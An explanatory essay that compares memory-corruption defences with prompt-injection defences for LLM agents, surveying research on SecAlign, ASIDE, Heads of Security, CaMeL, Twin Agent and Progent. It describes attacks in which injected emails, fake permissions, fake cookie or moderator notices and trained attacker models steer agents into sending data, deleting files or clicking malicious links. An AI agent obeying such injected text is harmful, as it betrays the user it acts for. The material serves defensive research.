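W^X leaves the overflow in place, so an attacker can still overwrite the return address, as long as the new address points to code that is already executable. Nearly every program loads the C standard library, which includes a function called `system` that runs any command it receives. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker points the return address at that function and supplies the command as data. Alexander Peslyak published an example in 1997, almost six years before OpenBSD adopted W^X.

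A return-to-libc attack can only call functions that already exist. In 2007, Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could get around this limit with return-oriented programming. The attacker searches existing code for short runs of instructions that end in a return. One run might load a number and another might add two numbers. The attacker then overwrites memory with a list of addresses, one for each run. Each time the processor reaches a return, it takes the next address from the list and continues there. Shacham found enough of these runs in the C library to perform any computation without adding any instructions.

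To make such attacks harder, operating systems began loading code at random addresses. Older 32-bit systems used only 16 random bits, so an attacker could try all 65,536 possible positions within minutes. Newer systems have far more positions, but a separate flaw that reveals one address can let an attacker work out the rest.

Control-flow integrity, proposed in 2005, instead restricts where a program can jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations of each jump and adds a check before it. For returns, the computer can keep a second, protected copy of every return address and compare the two, so return-oriented programming fails at the first false address. Other jumps are harder to restrict because a single jump in a large program may have many legitimate destinations, and the attacker can choose among them.

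Control-flow integrity also does not protect ordinary data. If an overflow changes the variable that records whether the user is an administrator, the program follows a path its programmer intended, but gives administrator access to someone who shouldn't have it.

### Programs that write their own code

Some programs have a good reason to write code and then run it. A browser, for example, uses a just-in-time compiler to speed up web pages by translating their JavaScript into machine code while the page is open. The compiler can make a page of memory writable, fill it, and then switch it to executable, or it can give the same memory two addresses, one for writing and one for running. Engineers disagree about which method is safer.

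With either method, a stranger's script determines what goes into executable memory. An attacker can choose numbers in the script that form useful machine instructions after translation. Firefox began switching permissions for its compiled JavaScript in 2016, but in 2023 Firefox dropped this protection on some platforms because it slowed the browser.

### What memory-safe languages have achieved

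A memory-safe language prevents the overflow itself. In Rust, for example, a program that tries to write past the end of a list stops instead of overwriting the memory after it. Google has adopted Rust for new Android code while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The security firm ThreatDown reports an earlier fall from 76% to 24% over six years. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), fewer than 50 by 2024, so their share did not shrink simply because other flaws became more common.

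Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is imprecise because it comes from one vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines, but even a rate five times as high would be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to find its vulnerabilities.

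That one flaw was a buffer overflow in image-decoding software. The mistake was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks. Such blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google found the flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that no program may touch.

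Rust also seems to save work. Google's programmers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### One sequence of tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The word "delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a web page. The model then updates the numbers at each position by mixing in information from earlier positions, in a step called attention. It repeats this step in dozens of layers and predicts the next token from the result.

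Developers put markers around each passage to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. The markers influence the model's calculations, but nothing in those calculations prevents a passage marked as a web page from directing the next action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists "non-executable data blocks" among the goals for future research.

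In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers matter. They placed identical web text inside each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own written reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with no markers and still 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's, so the writing style had overridden the label.

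Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this same confusion about the source, from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

### Training models to respect labels

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which a model gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in a tool's output. The model learns this from examples of conflicting instructions. In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained this way, and it resisted every fixed attack. They then used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write injections, and the best resulting attacker succeeded 97% of the time.

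StruQ uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data. The surrounding software deletes any copies of these markers from untrusted text, so an attacker cannot forge one. The developer also trains the model on examples where the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign gives the model two answers to each example, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

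Nasr and colleagues had already beaten both defences almost every time. Shilov and colleagues confirm that SecAlign is weak, using a different attack. Adding SecAlign lowered the highest attack success rate only from 97% to 85% on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 99% to 82% on Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B.

SecAlign also made Llama sometimes respond to earlier text instead of the current question. On school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 2.0% when the prompt included one worked example before the real question, and the researchers found that it often answered the example instead. In another conversation, the model wrote a recipe for Pad Thai, and the user then asked why nobody should give a mouse a cookie. The model answered, "Now, let's get back to cooking," and continued the recipe.

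The model seems to have learned to favour the first instruction in its input, which works in the training examples but is not the same as following the user. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might correct this.

### Giving data its own embeddings

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the label into the numbers that represent each token, called its embedding. It rotates the embedding of every token that comes from data, splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). "Delete" in a web page then has a different embedding from "delete" in the user's request. Rotation preserves the relationships between words, so the model can reuse much of what it has already learned. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't type an unrotated one.

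After ordinary training without attack examples, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate across six models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned vector to each data embedding instead of rotating it as ASIDE does, made little difference on average. A classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of a model with ISE, but the distinction faded in later layers more than it did with ASIDE.

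The rotation itself seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the injected text ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often.

These tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange with the model, which is far from how agents work. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model lost most of its ability to call tools. It completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other tests of agents. Three members of the team had helped develop ASIDE, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor results.

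An attacker can't forge ASIDE's label, but the model still has to learn what the label means. With W^X, the processor enforces the label regardless of what the program has learned.

### The NCSC's argument

David C argued in the NCSC's December 2025 article that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. A database carries out instructions but only stores or compares data, so parameters can enforce that distinction. Buffer overflows have the same kind of remedy. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction for a defence to enforce.

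He therefore wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, where companies built databases into their websites before learning to protect them and suffered a decade of breaches.

The argument is about current models, and David C presents its conclusion as likely, not certain. Ordinary memory did not distinguish code from data either until designers added permissions. But they had a natural place to put the check, because a processor reads data and fetches instructions in separate operations and can allow one while forbidding the other on the same page.

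A transformer uses the same operation, attention, to read both facts and commands. If Ana asks for a summary of an email, the email has to influence the output. A counterpart to W^X would have to allow that influence while stopping the email from influencing the model as a command, and nobody has found a point in the calculation where these two kinds of influence can be cleanly separated.

### A proposed proof of inseparability

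In June 2026, three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar, went further and presented a mathematical proof. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* argues that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside models of the current kind.

They write the input as *s*‖*u*, where *s* is the developer's trusted text and *u* is the untrusted text that follows. Some of the model's outputs are control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Their security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, requires that these decisions depend on what the untrusted text means and not on how somebody wrote it:

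If *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then Control(*s*‖*u*) = Control(*s*‖*u′*).

A model violates this property if it refuses a request in plain English but grants the same request in an unusual encoding. The proof covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no unforgeable way to keep them apart, and make control decisions from the combined result. It proceeds in four steps:

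1. The model cannot always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the model's internal representations of the two have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time.
2. Untrusted text affects the control decisions, because attention mixes it into the positions from which the model makes them. A model that ignored it completely could not do useful work.
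3. There are endless ways to write the same request, and training covers only some of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.
4. The defence must therefore fail for some wording, so the model cannot satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control.

A word has the same embedding wherever it comes from, but later layers also reflect the context, which can reveal the source. The first step therefore depends on an assumption by Pant and colleagues that the representations still overlap in those layers. To support it, they measured the distance between Llama 3.1 8B's representations of system prompts and of user messages. But they used a different measure of distance and averaged over whole passages, so the result does not settle whether the assumption holds.

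The argument's fourth step does not follow from its third. Training on a limited number of examples cannot guarantee that a model will treat every wording alike, but the model may still do so. The argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody can establish perfect security from examples alone.

The definition also fits prompt injection poorly. A model that obeyed every injected order, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control, because the property rules out only inconsistency. Even a sound proof about this property would therefore need a further argument to show that prompt injection is unavoidable.

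Pant and colleagues' result does not rule out future architectures. They exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention structurally blocks untrusted text from control decisions, and systems in which outside software authorises the model's actions. The last exemption already covers some agents built on today's models.

They also name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they recommend. But they require a label to survive unchanged through every layer, and ASIDE applies its rotation only at the start. Some injections still succeed against ASIDE, which shows that a label can be impossible for the attacker to forge and still not control what the model does.

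### Separation inside attention

Researchers who build separation into models make more modest claims. Shilov and colleagues write that "no finite evaluation can establish security", and they present their own defence, Heads of Security, as one component among several. The surrounding software already tracks which tokens came from a web page or an email and passes that information to the model, so the model does not have to work out where text came from, which is the problem in the first step of the proof.

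The defence then adjusts attention. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which assign weights to earlier tokens that determine how much the head draws on each one. Heads of Security multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, that depends on whether the tokens are trusted. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected order. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the request's share rises to 91% and the order's falls to 9%.

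Training sets the gates separately for each head, so a head involved in following instructions can largely ignore the web page while another still attends to it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the defence trains only 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. This gives the model less scope to learn unwanted behaviour. It solved the mathematics problems almost as well as before.

The strongest trained attacker succeeded only 10% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with these gates, and 1% against Llama. Attackers who could inspect the model's internal calculations reached a 50% success rate, but they needed about three times as much computing as they did against SecAlign or the undefended model. With W^X, by contrast, no amount of computing makes a processor run a page it has marked as data.

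The gates also had drawbacks. On AgentDyn, a test of agents, Llama completed 18.3% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 33.7%. GPT-OSS-20B warned users about 3.1% of the injections in their email, down from 11.0%. Most gates reduce attention to untrusted text, and a model that attends less to an injection is less likely to report it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on a model. The Heads of Security tests are compatible with that view, though they show that a better design can make attacks require considerably more effort.

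### Misusing what the agent already does

Even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, an agent would sometimes have to follow instructions from documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web page loading new scripts. A browser tracks the address each script came from and can restrict what the script does. It is much harder to establish where an instruction in an agent's context came from, and the agent has no reliable way to follow that instruction with reduced powers.

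Code reuse is a deeper problem because the attacker adds no code, only data for functions the program already has. An attacker can do much the same to an agent by giving it false information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked it only to read messages, and a second copy of the same model wrote emails meant to make it send one. The original emails, which falsely claimed that sending was authorised, worked less than 1% of the time. When the attacking copy could revise them after failures, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

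Reliable labels would probably have stopped many of those attacks, because the invented permission came from an email rather than from the user. They would not help in another case that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, in which an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If Ana has told her agent to pay approved refunds, the only instruction comes from her. The agent can correctly label the email as data, follow no instruction in it, and still pay a fraudulent claim. An agent that ignored all such statements would also refuse refunds that the department head really had approved.

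## Agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text

Nobody has found a dependable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model, but developers can divide the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages. If the plan is complete before the system opens an email, instructions in that email can't add a step to it.

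### One model plans and another reads

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed an early version of this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and can only reply with text. Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of the quarantined model at any moment.

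Ordinary software, called the controller, carries everything between the two. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller shows the email itself to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
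4. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and Ana sees the summary.

The privileged model handles only the variables' names, so it never reads anything a stranger wrote. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

He also describes several ways the design can fail. A malicious email could get the quarantined model to write a summary that persuades Ana to paste a block of scrambled private data into the attacker's website. A link or image in the summary could also leak data, so the software has to restrict both to approved sites. And a programmer who adds a feature may accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model, which would undo the protection. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, but he did not have a better one.

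### How CaMeL turns a request into a program

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the system works and which flaw in his own proposal it corrects.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. If Ana asks her agent to send the report to the address in Bob's notes, the program might look like this:

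```
notes = get_notes("Bob")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the email address in [notes]",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
report = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. At the second step, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and accepts only an answer formatted as an email address.

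The interpreter also keeps a record for each value of where it came from and who may read it. In Ana's case, the records might be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Bob's notes | Ana and Bob |
| address | Bob's notes, through the quarantined model | Ana and Bob |
| report | Ana's files | Ana and her colleagues |

A value derived from another inherits that value's sources, so the address still counts as coming from the notes. CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", although they work more like labels than like Hardy's tokens.

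Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a policy. A policy might always let the agent read notes, but let it send an email only if the recipient's address is trusted and the recipient is allowed to read the attachment.

Dividing the work this way also helps protect Ana's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her own computer. The company that hosts the larger planning model then sees her request but not her files.

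### An injected order and a false address

Suppose an attacker who can edit Bob's notes adds an instruction for any AI assistant to forward Ana's whole inbox to the attacker. The privileged model never reads this instruction. The quarantined model does, and may treat it as genuine, but it has no tools and can return only an email address. No step of the program opens the inbox, so the instruction has no effect.

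The attacker can instead replace Bob's address in the notes with bob@bamk.com, without adding any instructions. The quarantined model correctly returns the address it finds, and the program runs as planned. Without a policy to block it, the report goes to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original design, which protected the choice of actions but not the details that go into them.

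The policy has to catch the false address at the last step. The interpreter's record shows that the address came from the notes, not from Ana. The policy can allow the email if the address is already among her contacts; otherwise, the system can ask her to approve it. A stricter policy could refuse without asking, because the report is only for Ana's colleagues and bob@bamk.com is not a colleague's address.

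None of these rules can establish whether the address is really Bob's, because the records would look the same if Bob had changed his address and updated his notes himself. Ana would have to decide, much as she would on a suspicious login page, but her question is narrower because the system can show her the one address in doubt. If her employer's policy trusts everything in Bob's notes, the system accepts the false address without asking her.

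Someone also has to write and maintain these policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Willison finds it worrying. He has worked on application security for two decades and still has trouble with the permission settings in Amazon's cloud service.

### How many tasks CaMeL can do

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results that CaMeL's developers reported. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

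Smaller models lose much more. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran CaMeL with five of them on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using attacks that a program refined by trial and error:

| Model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
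| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The choice of model probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the 77%. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's developers reported only about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Writing a correct program without seeing the data is hard, and a weaker model makes more mistakes. A stronger planner should therefore reduce the loss in performance.

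Whether CaMeL's protection justifies the loss of useful work also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded half the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 1.8% to 0.5% but reduced useful work by 30 percentage points.

CaMeL's policies prevent some legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed 37.5% of them with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. However, some injections succeeded with the policies off.

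### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

How much CaMeL reduces agents' success rates differs greatly between kinds of task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, it solved as many travel tasks as the undefended agent. On tasks in an imitation Slack workspace, the success rate fell from 95% without CaMeL to 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43% with GPT-5.4-mini. Many travel tasks are requests for something like the highest-rated hotel under a certain price, so the planner can tell from the request which steps it needs. The Slack tasks more often require the agent to read a message or web page to find out what to do or whom to contact.

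Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave to outside text:

- **Fully specified:** Ana asks the agent to change her address and gives the new one.
- **Open parameters:** Ana asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, which contains the amount and the payee.
- **Open action:** Ana asks it to do everything on her to-do list, which is on a web page.

A planner can write a complete program for the first request. It can write the steps for the second and leave blanks for the quarantined model to fill. It cannot write the steps for the third because it isn't allowed to read the list.

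Requests that leave more for the agent to decide are also more dangerous without a defence. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded on 43% of fully specified tasks, 64% of those with open parameters, and 88% of those with an open action. So the tasks that CaMeL can't plan are often those where an ordinary agent most needs protection.

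Debugging is also a poor fit for a fixed plan. Hu and colleagues point out that a programmer runs the code, sees what fails, and forms a new theory about the cause. A plan written before the first test can't account for its result.

The worst result comes from AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. According to Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn reports that CaMeL solved none of the tasks with any model tested, and that no attack succeeded. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tools, so a lack of suitable policies may partly explain why it solved no tasks.

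### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding or rearranging the program's steps. This is a form of control-flow integrity, like the checks that restrict where a C program can jump. The policy limits which values each step may use. Both protections hold even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, but they leave several gaps.

CaMeL is not designed to prevent misleading text. If Ana asks for a summary of a document, an injection in it can produce a false summary, which she may act on. CaMeL also trusts whatever Ana types, including text she has copied from a malicious page.

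Information can leak without passing through a tool's inputs. If a program fetches a public web page once for each unpaid bill in Ana's inbox, the page's owner can count the requests and learn how many unpaid bills she has, even though no request contains anything private. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind, one of which used errors the attacker triggered on purpose.

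The plan can also change during a run. If a program fails, CaMeL gives the privileged model the error message and lets it write another, up to ten attempts in total by default. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that this retry loop lies outside the part of the system that checks policies, so each new attempt starts with no record that untrusted data may have shaped the error message. CaMeL censors the messages to limit this risk, but without a formal guarantee. The paper also reports unexpected behaviour in how CaMeL's interpreter passes on its records, and offers an alternative interpreter with a mathematical proof that it tracks them correctly.

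CaMeL leaves another gap when agents delegate to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers a group of agents that CaMeL protects separately. If the first agent copies a phrase from a web page into its instructions for the second, the second agent's planner receives that phrase as part of a trusted request. The proposed fix, Multi-CaMeL, requires agents to pass untrusted values to one another as separate variables with their records attached, much as a parameterised query keeps a customer's name separate from the SQL.

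Other software can at least inspect a program written in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the whole program before it runs, with a tool engineers use to verify that a system's steps always occur in a permitted order. A rule might require Ana's confirmation before any high-impact action. If any path through the program breaks the rule, the privileged model has to repair and resubmit the program. CaMeL still checks each value as the program runs.

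### Fixed plans for agents that operate a screen

Desktop agents normally look at the screen after every click, which makes planning everything in advance seem very difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can work to some extent if the planner writes a program with branches for many possibilities. The program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching branch.

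CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines with about four branches on AgentDojo, but 213 lines with about 40 branches on desktop tasks. Roughly half of each desktop program went unused in any one run.

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt. It completed 57% in at least one of five attempts, but a user would benefit from the extra attempts only if something could identify the successful one. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

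The branches give attackers a new target. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step that closes cookie notices, so the quarantined model located the fake one and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's website. In this kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker influences which of the program's branches runs, or where a planned click lands, without adding a step to the program.

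CaMeL's policies are little help here, and Foerster and colleagues left them out. A policy can have a rule about sending email, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will close a notice, delete a file or buy something. They tried two other checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that used another model's assessment, but their attacks got past both.

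*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar attack on this system. The user asks the agent to upvote a forum post, and the program includes a step to find that post's upvote button. The attacker writes a fake moderator notice saying that the site has rearranged its voting buttons. The attacker is trying to make the quarantined model return the location of the downvote button on a different post, without changing the program.

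### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what untrusted text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern restricts what the agent can do.

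| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't read or respond to anything it fetches |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading any untrusted text | The agent can't change its plan, and injected text can still alter what it writes in an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Most of what the documents contain never reaches the final step |
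| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by the names of variables | The planner can't adapt to what the text contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The program must anticipate every case, and injected text can still alter the values it uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of anything in the message that the system didn't carry over |

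The first pattern suits a customer service chatbot that only has to send people to the right page, such as the one for changing a password. The third suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and reports whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but an attacker could also get a file sent by supplying a real invoice. The malicious file can't make the agent send other files.

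Context minimisation, unlike the others, protects against malicious instructions from the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search for current offers and deletes the customer's message. The model then writes its reply from the search results alone.

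A restricted answer is safe only if an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In his commentary on the patterns, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether even 30 characters is too many, because an attacker might invent a function name implying that deleting all the files is a compliance requirement.

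### Separate agents for reading and sending email

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured the effect of dividing work between two agents in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. A reader agent reads the emails and writes a summary, but has no tool for sending email. An actor agent can send email, but sees only the summary. The design can also require the reader to write the summary in JSON, with separate fields for the sender, subject, content and any requested actions.

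Their attacks came from a public contest in which people had tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. After removing failed and duplicate entries, Cheng and Tsao had 22,899 attacks. They tried each one on a single undefended agent running GPT-5-mini, and 649 succeeded, or 2.83%. They then tested the defences on only those 649:

| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
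|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent that writes a JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, ordinary summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

The 100% figure results from how the attacks were chosen and does not show how vulnerable the undefended agent usually is. The selection also makes the defences look slightly more effective than they are, because a model's output varies by chance and some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt even with no defence.

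The contestants wrote the attacks to beat older models with other defences. None of them knew that a second agent would stand between the email and the sending tool, so the attacks were not adapted to this design. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks meant to survive the summary.

Such attacks seem possible because the actor still reads text that an attacker can influence. Material from the injection reached 63.7% of the JSON summaries. The actor did not act on it in these tests, but that depended on the model's behaviour. In Willison's design, by contrast, the actor would have received only the name of a variable. Cheng and Tsao did not report how often their two agents completed legitimate tasks, so it is unknown how much the protection interferes with legitimate work.

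### Short hints instead of a fixed plan

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues built, also lets some untrusted text through, but limits its length. It has an Explore Agent, which reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read untrusted text directly. Before each of the Safe Agent's steps, the Explore Agent reviews the steps taken so far and may send a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. These hints let the Safe Agent change course as it works, which CaMeL's planner can't easily do.

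Twin Agent's design relies on the observation that injections against the latest models tend to be long, because they have to persuade the model. A separate detector also checks each hint and blocks suspicious ones. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, neither safeguard rules out an attack, and Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee.

The test used 232 software bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real programs. Each bug report included an added instruction to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. The Safe Agent could read and change the program but could not see the bug report.

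| Test | Design | Tasks solved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

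Two of these comparisons are somewhat unfair to the alternatives. The agents that could not communicate solved nothing because the one doing the repairs never learned what the bug was. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL only three attempts at each program instead of ten, which they say lowered its score from about 35%. Even so, Twin Agent solved far more tasks. It cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent on the software bugs, and on AgentDojo's Slack tasks the score fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

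Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used a program to refine each of 20 malicious hints over 100 rounds, and added a second injection telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word, which it did every time. The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks. The Safe Agent eventually carried out the attack in 11 tasks, or 4.7% of the 232. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again.

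Hu and colleagues attribute the 11 failures to chance variation in the model's output. Even chance failures matter to a project that accepts bug reports from anyone, because an attacker can file many of them. The test also left out a stronger attack that adapts over several turns, because it would have cost too much. The Explore Agent can send a hint before every step, so an attacker might spread a long argument over many short hints.

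### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers had tested CaMeL and similar systems mostly on fixed attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks. A defence outside the model should be harder to beat, because the attacker has to persuade the model and also reach the goal through actions that the policy permits, but few people had tested whether it is.

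They tested it on Progent, which checks the name and inputs of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may loosen them as the task proceeds. The researchers targeted this weak point with an injection that described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

| AgentDojo tasks | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
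|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used a single handwritten template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored every injection in the office tasks even without Progent. They also work for a company that builds defences of this type. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

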